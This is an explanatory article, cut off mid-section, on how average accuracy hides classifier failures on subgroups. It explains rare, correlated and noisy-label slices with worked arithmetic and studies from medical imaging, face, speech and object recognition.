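# Rare, Correlated and Mislabelled Subgroups: Three Causes of Hidden Model Underperformance

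## How an average score hides a failing subgroup, and where the three causes come from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into categories. Its developers usually judge it by the share of test cases it gets right. A classifier can score well on this measure and still fail on a recognisable group of cases, and developers won't see the failure if nobody has marked which cases belong to the group. Researchers often identify three causes. The group may have been rare in the data from which the program learned. The program may rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer but is missing or reversed in this group. Or the group's labels may be wrong unusually often. The right fix depends on the cause. Collecting more examples helps if the group was rare, but does little if the new labels are as bad as the old ones.

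Suppose a team wants a program that reports whether a photograph contains a bird. The team gathers photographs and gives each one a target label, written Y, which is the right answer, "bird" or "no bird". Most of the photographs go into the training set. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels in that set, and the resulting program is the model. The team keeps the remaining photographs as a test set and uses them only for scoring.

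The label "bird" covers finer, unlabelled categories called subclasses, such as birds in flight and birds in nests. An attribute, written C, is a property of a photograph other than the one the model has to predict, such as a blue sky in the background. A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute a person can recognise, such as nest photographs or photographs of empty sky. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* lists "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" as synonyms for "slice". It also describes an audit of a widely used image classifier, which suggested that the model struggled with race cars and with photographs taken from inside a car, both rare subclasses of "car".

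The general problem is called hidden stratification, a term from medicine. It occurs when a class contains unlabelled subclasses on which a model performs differently. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that medical labels are coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected failures on small subclasses to do disproportionate harm because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones.

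### The arithmetic of averaging

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a slice makes up a share p of the test set, then

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy inside the slice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy outside it).

Suppose nest photographs make up 1% of the test set, and the model classifies 95% of the other photographs correctly but only 50% of the nests, no better than a coin toss. Overall accuracy is then 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 95% = 94.55%. A model that handled nests as well as the rest would score 95%, so the 45-point gap on nests lowers overall accuracy by 0.45 points.

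A loss of that size is hard to see even for someone looking for it. With 10,000 test photographs, random variation in which photographs are selected moves a 95% score by about 0.4 points in either direction. The failing slice adds 45 errors to an expected 500. With 1,000 test photographs, the margin is about 1.4 points, and only ten of the photographs show nests.

Averaging can help cause a subgroup failure as well as hide it, because a learning algorithm usually minimises the average error, or loss, over the training set. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) observes that a rare slice hardly affects this loss, so the model may never learn to classify its members. Domino is a slice discovery method, an algorithm that searches labelled data for coherent groups on which a model performs badly.

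The size of the hidden differences is easiest to check on data with labelled subclasses. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper under the 2019 title, used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of equal size. They trained a model on the broad labels alone and then scored each subclass separately. The worst subclass scored more than 30 points below its class. To rule out chance, they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, and the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from training, accuracy on dolphins dropped from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class of marine mammals dropped only from 69% to 65%. Dolphins make up a fifth of that class. If they had made up 1%, their 14-point loss would have lowered the class score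 by only 0.14 points.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays that had no ready-made subclasses. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex, race or the direction of the X-ray beam, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups formed by a clustering algorithm. In the worst group, the model labelled nearly every image positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly labelled only 2% of the other images negative.

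Some of that spread comes from how the clusters were made up. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the clusters, which by itself changes accuracy. The clustering also used the model's own predictions, so a cluster full of positive predictions is partly a product of the method. But measures that do not depend on the share of sick patients also varied widely. The overall accuracy of 0.87 also hid the fact that the model caught only 47% of the enlarged hearts across the whole test set. That accuracy came mostly from the far more numerous images without an enlarged heart.

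Language models are also usually given a single overall score. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that industry leaderboards rarely report scores by subgroup.

### When a gap counts as a failure

Every model does a little better on some groups than on others, so a study of failing slices needs a threshold. Eyuboglu and colleagues define degraded performance as follows. Let h be the model, X an input and Y its label. Let ℓ be the score for one prediction (for accuracy, 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if not), and let S be 1 for inputs inside the slice and 0 for all others. The model's performance on the slice is degraded if

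E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε.

In words, average accuracy inside the slice is more than a margin ε below average accuracy outside it. The margin depends on the application, and the authors used 10 percentage points in their experiments. The nest photographs qualify, with 50% accuracy against 95% outside the slice, but they would not at 86%, because the gap would be only 9 points.

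The formal definition compares performance on a slice with performance on the rest of the data, whereas Stanford AI Lab's informal version compares it with the model's overall performance. The two gaps are nearly the same for a slice that makes up 1% of the data, but they differ more for a large slice. If a model scores 80% on half the data and 92% on the other half, its overall score is 86%, so the gap is 12 points by the formal definition and 6 points by the informal one.

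The 10-point threshold is a convention, and the number of failing groups depends heavily on it. Bissoto and colleagues used a test of statistical significance instead and found that accuracy differed, upwards or downwards, in 11 of their 15 groups. Only three of those groups fail by the 10-point rule, one of them barely. A related measure, worst-group accuracy, needs no threshold because it is the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group, but someone has to define the groups first.

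The definition also assumes that training and test data come from the same source in the same proportions. A model can therefore have a failing slice even on data from the hospital or photo collection that supplied its training data. The inequality does not include the cause of the failure, so a rare slice, a correlation slice and a noisy-label slice can all satisfy it with the same numbers.

### From four suspected factors to three slice types

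Oakden-Rayner and colleagues hypothesised in 2019 that four characteristics of a subclass contribute to poor performance: low prevalence, poor label quality, subtle distinguishing features, and spurious correlation, meaning an attribute that tends to occur with the target without causing it. The only source they cite for the list is a law-review article on data-driven policing. The 2020 version adds a short rationale. A model should be expected to perform worse when it has few examples or a noisy training signal. Ordinary training favours easier features over harder ones. And a model that has learned to rely on a correlated attribute tends to perform badly where that attribute is absent.

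The evidence for the four factors was uneven. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested low prevalence and poor label quality separately by altering CIFAR-100. In two of their three medical datasets, the failing subclass combined several factors, so each factor's contribution remained unknown.

In an intermediate step, *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2020) built a mathematical model of how coarse labels arise and instead distinguished two main causes, inherent hardness and dataset imbalance. A subclass is inherently hard if it resembles another class so closely that no model could separate them well. Imbalance harms small subclasses because training optimises the average, but this harm can be repaired if the subclass labels are known. In the paper's worked example, the small subclasses are those in which a second attribute does not have its usual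 pairing with the label, so "imbalance" covers both plain rarity and reliance on a correlated attribute.

Eyuboglu and colleagues separated those two again and added label errors. Drawing on the 2019 paper and their own literature survey, they named three "common slice types": rare slices, correlation slices and noisy-label slices. They do not explain why they dropped subtle features. A likely reason is that they wanted to test slice discovery methods on many models with known failures. The three types they kept are easy to create by removing examples from a subclass, imposing a correlation or flipping some labels, but no equally simple edit makes a subclass subtler.

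Their survey, in an appendix, has 13 entries.

| Slice type | Entries | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 7 | Classifying skin lesions; detecting melanoma, collapsed lungs, hip fractures, COVID-19 and pneumonia; predicting gender from photographs of the iris |
| Rare | 5 | Detecting hip fractures; classifying gender from faces; recognising speech; recognising household objects; linking names in text to the right entity |
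| Noisy-label | 1 | Classifying malformed heart valves |

Eight of the 13 entries concern medical imaging, including six of the seven correlation slices. The rare slices come from a wider range of fields. Two entries, the collapsed lungs and the rare hip fractures, come from the Oakden-Rayner paper, so the survey is only partly independent support for it. The counts are also weak evidence of how often each cause occurs in practice, because researchers publish the failures they looked for, and a model that relies on a chest drain makes a more striking report than one with a few hundred bad labels.

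The survey's only noisy-label entry does not document a failing slice. In *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences*, Fries, Varma and colleagues (2019) used five hand-written rules to label heart scans automatically. The rules were individually poor, but the team combined their votes statistically, and a model trained on 4,239 scans labelled this way clearly outperformed one trained on 106 scans labelled by a cardiologist. They did not measure label errors or model accuracy for any subgroup of patients, and the test set contained only three malformed valves, too few to make such measurements practical. Eyuboglu and colleagues reasonably infer that such rules may miss coherent slices and that a model may then underperform on them. The survey leaves out a better candidate from the Oakden-Rayner paper, a set of bone and joint X-rays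 whose labels missed 40% of the cases of degenerative joint disease.

Label errors account for about a quarter of the failures planted in the *Domino* evaluation but only one in thirteen of those reported in the survey. Of the 1,235 trained models in the evaluation, 706 have correlation slices, 327 have noisy-label slices and 202 have rare slices. Good results on the benchmark are not evidence that label errors are a common cause of failure outside it.

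The classification is a practical working summary of reported cases. It is not derived from a theory of how models fail, and there is no proof that the three types cover every possibility or never overlap. Two classifications that do start from theory are a useful check, because each lacks one of the three types.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, begin with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input x as a combination of core features, which really indicate the label y, and attributes a, which do not. The probability that a model should assign to a label then splits into three factors:

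P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The derivation assumes that the first factor is reliable. Skewed training data can distort the middle factor when attributes are correlated with a label (spurious correlations) or rare (attribute imbalance), and the last factor when labels are rare (class imbalance). A fourth type, attribute generalisation, covers attributes that never appear in training. None of the four types covers wrong labels, because the derivation also assumes that y is correct.

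Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, start from causal diagrams in which the recorded label may not match the patient's real condition. They derive three mechanisms: a disease looks different in different groups, it is more common in some groups than in others, or the quality of the image labels differs between groups. This list adds label error. It drops rarity as such because Jones and Glocker ask what a "perfect" model, with no error on its biased training data, would learn. A shortage of examples is a difficulty for real models, which have to learn from the limited data available.

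The three-way list is less principled than either of these, but it covers both the shortage of examples and the faulty label, which may be why it has lasted. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) still plant the same three kinds of failure in chest X-ray data, cite both original papers for them, and require the same 10-point gap in accuracy. In the bird classifier, the three causes would work as follows.

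| Cause | What is wrong in the data | What the model does | What the errors look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | The training set has very few birds in nests | It never learns to recognise them, since mistakes on so few photographs barely change the average loss | Missed birds, concentrated in nest photographs |
| Correlation slice | Birds and sky nearly always appear together | It treats sky as a sign of a bird | Missed birds where there is no sky, and false alarms on empty sky |
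| Noisy-label slice | Annotators marked many distant birds as "no bird" | It learns the annotators' mistake along with their correct labels | Missed birds in distant shots, repeating the annotators' mistake |

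## Rare subgroups: too few training examples

Suppose the bird classifier's training set has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show nests. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, and the average that training minimises splits into two parts:

average loss = 0.01 × (average loss on nests) + 0.99 × (average loss on everything else).

If nests make up 1% of the training photographs, an adjustment that raises the loss on each nest photograph by 0.5 and lowers the loss on each of the others by 0.01 changes the average loss by 0.005 − 0.0099 = −0.0049, so training moves the model in that direction. The loss on each nest photograph can rise by almost 99 times as much as the loss on each of the others falls, and the average will still drop.

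Sohoni and colleagues proved that this trade can ruin accuracy on a small subclass even when a good solution exists. Their example uses linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, and rare subclasses that also break a correlation. For some such datasets, accuracy on the worst subclass after ordinary training is at most a constant times p, the rare subclasses' share of the data, so it goes to zero as p does. If training instead minimises the loss of the worst-performing subclass, accuracy on every subclass approaches 100%.

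A model with more freedom than a straight line may not have to make the trade. Once it handles the common photographs well, they contribute little loss, and the rare ones make up a larger share of the total. If the average loss is 2 on nests and 0.02 on everything else, the nests account for about half of the total despite being 1% of the photographs. Deep neural networks, the flexible models used in modern image recognition, usually reach this point. Feldman (2019) noted in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that they typically classify 95–100% of their training examples correctly, even when they get only 50–80% of the test examples right. The rare examples' small share of the loss can therefore explain why a network learns them late, or never learns them if training stops early, but not why a network that classifies all 100 training nests correctly misses new ones.

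The more likely reason is lack of variety. If most of the 100 photographs show nests on leafy branches, a twig texture, a green blur and the outline of a sitting bird may all separate them equally well from the "no bird" photographs. Nothing in the data favours the outline, though only the outline would still work for a nest on a chimney. The thousands of photographs of birds in flight are varied enough to rule out most coincidences of this sort.

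A subgroup that makes up a small share of the data needs a different remedy from one that has few examples. Counting every nest photograph ten times raises the nests' share of the loss to about 9% but adds no new nests. Collecting ten times as many photographs of everything leaves the share at 1% but provides 1,000 nests to learn from.

### Memorising the long tail

Feldman's paper is mainly about how a learning algorithm should handle kinds of example that appear only once. He treats each class as a mixture of distinct subpopulations, such as photos of a bird species taken close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail are rare. Subpopulations need not match categories that a person would name, so a slice such as "nests" could contain dozens of them.

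A subpopulation that makes up 1/n of the world has about a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of n examples, and about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. If it is absent, and nothing else in the data gives away its label, the model can only guess. If it appears once, the model can memorise the label. Feldman defines the memorisation of training example i as

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data is right on i] − Pr[model trained without i is right on i].

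If 95% of models trained with a certain nest photograph classify it correctly, but only 20% of models trained without it do, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.75.

Memorising a freak photograph gains nothing, because nothing like it will turn up again. Memorising the only example of a subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n does help, because other members will turn up in the test data. A single example doesn't reveal which case applies, so an algorithm that wants the second benefit has to memorise the freaks too. Feldman's main result puts a price on refusing:

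expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the average true frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once in training. If f is a subpopulation's frequency, then τ = E[f²(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹], where n is the number of training examples. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of about 15%.

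The model is deliberately extreme because it assumes that many labels cannot be worked out from the rest of the data. Real nests contain birds with beaks and feathers, which also appear elsewhere in the training data. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much memorisation matters in practice.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100, the image collection from the dolphin experiment. They compared networks trained with and without each training image to estimate how much that image affected accuracy on itself and on every test image. They found that 888 test images, about 9% of the test set, depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 774 of those depended on just one. When they removed the influential training images and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from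 72.14% to 45.38%.

Accuracy was certain to fall somewhat, because Feldman and Zhang had picked the 888 images for their dependence on the removed ones. But the 888 accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points by which overall accuracy fell, so the removed images were useful for almost nothing else. Part of the effect comes from careless data collection, since the pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, though, and mostly linked separate photographs that looked alike.

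Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found the same pattern in three text-classification tasks, where removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The most memorised examples were also atypical. In film reviews, positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorised negative sentences, compared with 23% in negative sentences overall.

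A more direct test is to stop a network from memorising and see which classes lose accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra, random label and trained a small add-on to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. This is possible only if the representation identifies the individual image, so they penalised the network whenever the add-on succeeded. On the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On smaller subsets of ImageNet it no longer helped, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy while leaving training accuracy unchanged. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the penalised network could no longer predict the rare classes correctly.

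Becker and colleagues hypothesise that a network prevented from memorising relies on whatever the few examples happen to share, such as the green blur in the nest photographs. This fits the results. The penalty also helped when they deliberately added wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. The ability to memorise helps a network learn rare nests, but it also lets the network learn annotators' mistakes.

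So memorisation is better seen as a partial remedy for scarcity than as the cause of the failure. How much it helps depends partly on the network's design. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, and mixed in unfamiliar characters that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed the three images separately could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse if they processed the three images together or if a strong penalty kept them from memorising. The accompanying proof covers only linear models, and adding digits is very different from recognising birds. But the result suggests that a suitable model trained on one photograph of a nest and, separately, one night-time photograph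 might be able to handle a nest at night.

Based on their results, Feldman and Zhang warn that anything that limits memorisation, such as compressing a model or training it to protect privacy, is likely to harm performance on under-represented groups more than on others.

### Hip fractures: the rarest group was not the worst

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied an existing model that detected hip fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Overall, when given one X-ray with a fracture and one without, the model ranked the fractured hip as more suspicious 99.4% of the time. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance so the team could calculate the model's sensitivity, the share of fractures it caught, for each subclass.

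| Subclass | Cases | Share | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 100% | 0.981 |
| *By location* | | | |
| Subcapital (just below the head of the thigh bone) | 169 | 26% | 0.987 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the bone) | 81 | 13% | 0.911 |
| Pertrochanteric (through the bony knobs below the neck) | 319 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Subtrochanteric (below the knobs) | 29 | 5% | 0.957 |
| *By appearance* | | | |
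| Subtle | 38 | 6% | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 29% | 0.983 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 30% | 1.000 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 36% | 0.996 |
| Comminuted (in several pieces) | 169 | 26% | 1.000 |

Sensitivity was significantly lower than overall for two subclasses, cervical and subtle fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the cervical result as support for the idea that low prevalence harms performance, but subtrochanteric fractures were less than half as common and the model detected a larger share of them. Cervical fractures, at 13%, also would not count as rare in the experiments of Eyuboglu and colleagues, who built their rare slices at 1% to 10% of a class.

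The subtrochanteric figure is very uncertain, though. With 29 cases, each missed fracture lowers sensitivity by 3.4 points. The published 0.957 isn't possible with 29 cases, since one miss gives 0.966 and two give 0.931, so it was probably calculated from a different number of images. If the model missed one fracture in 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to almost 1, which includes both the cervical and overall figures. The same method gives an interval of about 0.83 to 0.96 for cervical fractures, which excludes the overall 0.981. The data therefore support the claim that the model was worse than average on cervical fractures, but not that it was better on subtrochanteric ones.

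Other data better support the claim that rarity alone does not determine performance. For instance, bone X-rays showing metal hardware were uncommon but easy for a model to detect. In the hip data, sensitivity is lowest for fractures that are by definition hard to see. The table also doesn't break down fracture location by appearance, so many of the cervical fractures may have been subtle. Nobody varied the number of cervical fractures in training to test whether scarcity lowered accuracy. The same group's dolphin experiment did vary the number of training examples, so it is much better evidence that scarcity by itself lowers accuracy.

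A 2025 audit of mammography models, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, found that they were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This held after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. The adjustment rules out some rival explanations, but it doesn't show whether models miss distortion because they had few training examples of it or because it is hard to see.

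### Faces, voices and household objects

Studies published between 2018 and 2020 reported the best-known failures that researchers attribute to rarity. Their figures apply only to products of that period. Most of the systems were commercial services that outsiders could test but not inspect, so the studies provide much stronger evidence of performance gaps than of their causes.

In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female. The test used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale, which the study divided into lighter and darker halves. The error rates were as follows.

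| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform, which could have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of comparable resolution and covered a wide range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while all three services classified every lighter-skinned woman correctly.

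The check makes poor photographs an unlikely cause, but it doesn't establish that rarity is the cause. None of the three companies described its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru found that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two public face collections, which makes a similar shortage in the companies' data plausible. But Face++ misclassified fewer darker-skinned men than lighter-skinned women, so a general shortage of dark-skinned faces can't fully explain the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or gendered styles of appearance that were under-represented in the training data. If the services relied on a cue such as hair length, part of the failure would be due to correlation rather than rarity.

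For speech, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, got closer to a cause. They tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 black and 42 white speakers. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and by length. Their measure was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

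where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the service substituted, left out and inserted, and N is the number of words the person actually said. The average was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five services showed a gap, from 0.27 against 0.15 at Microsoft to 0.45 against 0.23 at Apple. If a transcript with more than half as many errors as words is useless, 23% of the clips from black speakers failed, against 1.6% of those from white speakers.

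The two sets of interviews came from separate projects in different parts of the United States, so recording conditions or regional accents might have played a part. The results from Rochester, New York, are evidence against these being the main explanation. Black speakers there used few features of African American Vernacular English, the study's main focus, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 of white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many of these features per word, the median was 0.38.

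Koenecke and colleagues then asked which part of the software was failing. The words confirmed to be in each service's vocabulary covered 98–99% of what both groups said, so vocabulary was not the problem. The gap was just as large when black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the fault lies in the acoustic model, the part that turns sound into candidate words. A shortage of African American speech in the training recordings would produce this pattern, and they recommend more diverse recordings. But they could not count the hours of such speech in any company's data, so this explanation is also an inference, though better supported than the one for faces.

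Their check of grammar is an early measurement of dialect in language models, and it shows how a good average can hide poor performance on dialect grammar. The services' own language models were not public, so Koenecke and colleagues used three that were, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 averaged 45 on the black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so it appeared to handle the black speakers' speech better. But its perplexity was 305 on "he a pastor", which drops the verb as the dialect allows, compared with 67 on "he's a pastor". Koenecke and colleagues think the average was lower for the black speakers at least partly because those in the sample used fewer different words, which makes the next word easier to predict.

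For household objects, the labels themselves are in doubt. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial services and one model trained on public data. The test photographs came from Dollar Street, a project that documented everyday belongings in 264 homes across 54 countries. A system was counted as correct if any of its top five answers matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

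DeVries and colleagues mapped where the photographs in three widely used public collections came from, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. This shows that such images are rare in common training data, but not that they are rare in the commercial services' own data. DeVries and colleagues also name a second cause: collecting images by searching for English words, which misses photographs tagged in other languages. They mention that some Dollar Street labels describe an object's purpose, so a pot used to keep things cool can be labelled "refrigerator", and a model that correctly answers "pot" is marked wrong.

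Later projects have tried to separate these explanations by adding information to the same photographs. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of the images with three typical examples of each object and recorded differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. These records help to distinguish an unfamiliar kind of toothbrush from a familiar one at an odd angle. The *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) labels each photograph with the object's function and its ordinary name. A straw mat that Dollar Street files under "bed" is labelled as an "object used for sleeping" and as a "straw mat". A researcher can then check whether a model failed to recognise the mat or recognised it but did not label it a bed.

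Rarity is easier to measure directly in text. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Orr and colleagues on linking names in text to the right person, place or thing, such as deciding whether "Lincoln" means the president or the city in Nebraska. Anyone with the training text can count how often it mentions each one and compare accuracy with the count, which was impossible for the commercial face and speech services. But accuracy may also depend on other differences between common and rare names. An obscure Lincoln is rare in the training text, but it also shares its name with a famous one, and a model that always guesses the president will usually be right.

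## Correlated subgroups: reliance on an attribute that is not the target

When birds and sky nearly always appear together in training, the bird classifier can score well by detecting sky. Let Y be 1 if a photograph contains a bird and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if it contains sky and 0 otherwise. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the correlation slice as the cases where C ≠ Y, which are two of the four cells below.

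| | Sky (C = 1) | No sky (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird (Y = 1)** | Aligned: sky points to the right answer | Conflicting: the model misses the bird |
| **No bird (Y = 0)** | Conflicting: the model reports a bird that isn't there | Aligned: the lack of sky points to the right answer |

Reliance on sky therefore causes two opposite errors. It raises the model's score for "bird" where there is sky, so the model misses fewer birds there but gives more false alarms. Where there is no sky, it lowers the score, so the model misses more birds but gives fewer false alarms. An auditor who reviews only missed birds will not find the images where sky causes false alarms. The team also can't fix the model by changing the score threshold for "bird", because lowering it catches more birds in woodland but adds false alarms on empty sky.

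### When the shortcut is the best predictor

Relying on the wrong attribute can be the best way to maximise average accuracy. Suppose that half the photographs show a bird, half show sky, and sky matches the label in 90% of them. The correlation between C and Y is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose also that the only other evidence is the outline of a bird, which gives the right answer 85% of the time, whether or not sky does. Out of 1,000 photographs:

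| | Outline right | Outline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky matches the label | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Sky conflicts with the label | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The sky and the outline disagree in 135 + 85 = 220 photographs, and the sky indicates the correct label in 135 of them. Following the sky whenever they disagree therefore gives the best average accuracy. A model that does this gets 90% overall but 0% on the 100 conflicting photographs. A model that followed the outline would get 85% on the conflicting photographs and 85% overall, which is five points lower on the overall accuracy that training rewards.

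More photographs in the same proportions would not help, since the best policy would stay the same. Adding conflicting photographs until they were as common as aligned ones would make sky useless for prediction and the outline the best guide. The new model would then score 85% on the original mix, five points worse than before. A team that cares only about average accuracy, and expects the mix never to change, has no reason to add them.

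The example is deliberately extreme. If the outline were right more than 90% of the time, the best policy would be to follow it. Evidence in real photographs also varies in strength, and a large, sharp bird should outweigh the lack of sky even in a model that usually relies on the background. Accuracy on real conflicting cases is therefore often poor but not zero.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports an experiment with nearly the same structure. It uses Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict at most 75% of them. Colour matches the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A network with ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A network trained on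 grey digits scored 73.0% on the test data. A network that used only colour would have scored about 10%, so the first network used shape, but only a little.

### Simplicity bias

The bird is clearly visible in most photographs of birds, so by the arithmetic above, a model that recognised the bird would have no reason to use the sky. Networks often rely on such shortcuts anyway. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label.

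*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured this reliance using images made by joining two pictures. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then shuffled one half between images to see which half the networks were using. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. The networks could have learned the vehicles, since one of the four designs scored 95.4% when trained on vehicles alone.

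The explanation is circular unless "simple" is defined. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if fewer straight cuts are needed to separate the classes. One cut is enough if all the positive examples have high values of the feature and all the negative ones have low values, but six are needed if the classes alternate in seven bands. In artificial data built from such features, networks used only the one-cut feature, even when 249 more complex features each predicted the label perfectly.

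The networks also relied on the one-cut feature when it was the worse predictor. In another test, it could classify only 95% of cases correctly, while each seven-band feature could classify all of them. The networks learned the bands and scored 100% on new data when the one-cut feature was absent, but scored about 95% when it was present. Shuffling the one-cut feature then reduced their score to 50%. They still fitted between 98% and almost 100% of their training examples, apparently by memorising the exceptions to the one-cut rule instead of learning the bands. A bird classifier could likewise memorise its training photographs of birds in woodland and still depend on sky to classify new ones.

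It is less certain how far simplicity bias extends to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because features are hard to define in other data. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the misleading attributes in real data tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for a blue background, but less obviously true of a faint difference between two X-ray machines.

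Simplicity bias can also hurt a group when there is no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found such harm in balanced data with no obvious misleading attribute, simply because one group was more complex for the model than another. Evidence of simplicity bias is therefore not enough to show that a failing group is a correlation slice.

### Gradient starvation

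A second explanation is that learning the easy feature leaves the network little training signal for learning the others. Networks usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Each photograph then pushes the model's output towards the correct label with a strength equal to the probability the model still gives to the wrong one, so a photograph that the model already classifies correctly with confidence has almost no effect.

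Take 100 photographs and a model that starts at 50% for every one of them. The total push is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If the outline of the bird always points to the right answer, all of that push favours learning the outline. Now suppose the model learns sky first, and sky matches the label in 90 of the 100. The model becomes 90% confident in whatever sky suggests, so the remaining push is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 18. If sky matches in 99 of them, the remainder is about 2, and if it matches in all 100, the push shrinks towards zero. In general, when the attribute matches the label in a share m of the training data, the fraction of the original push that remains is

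4m(1 − m).

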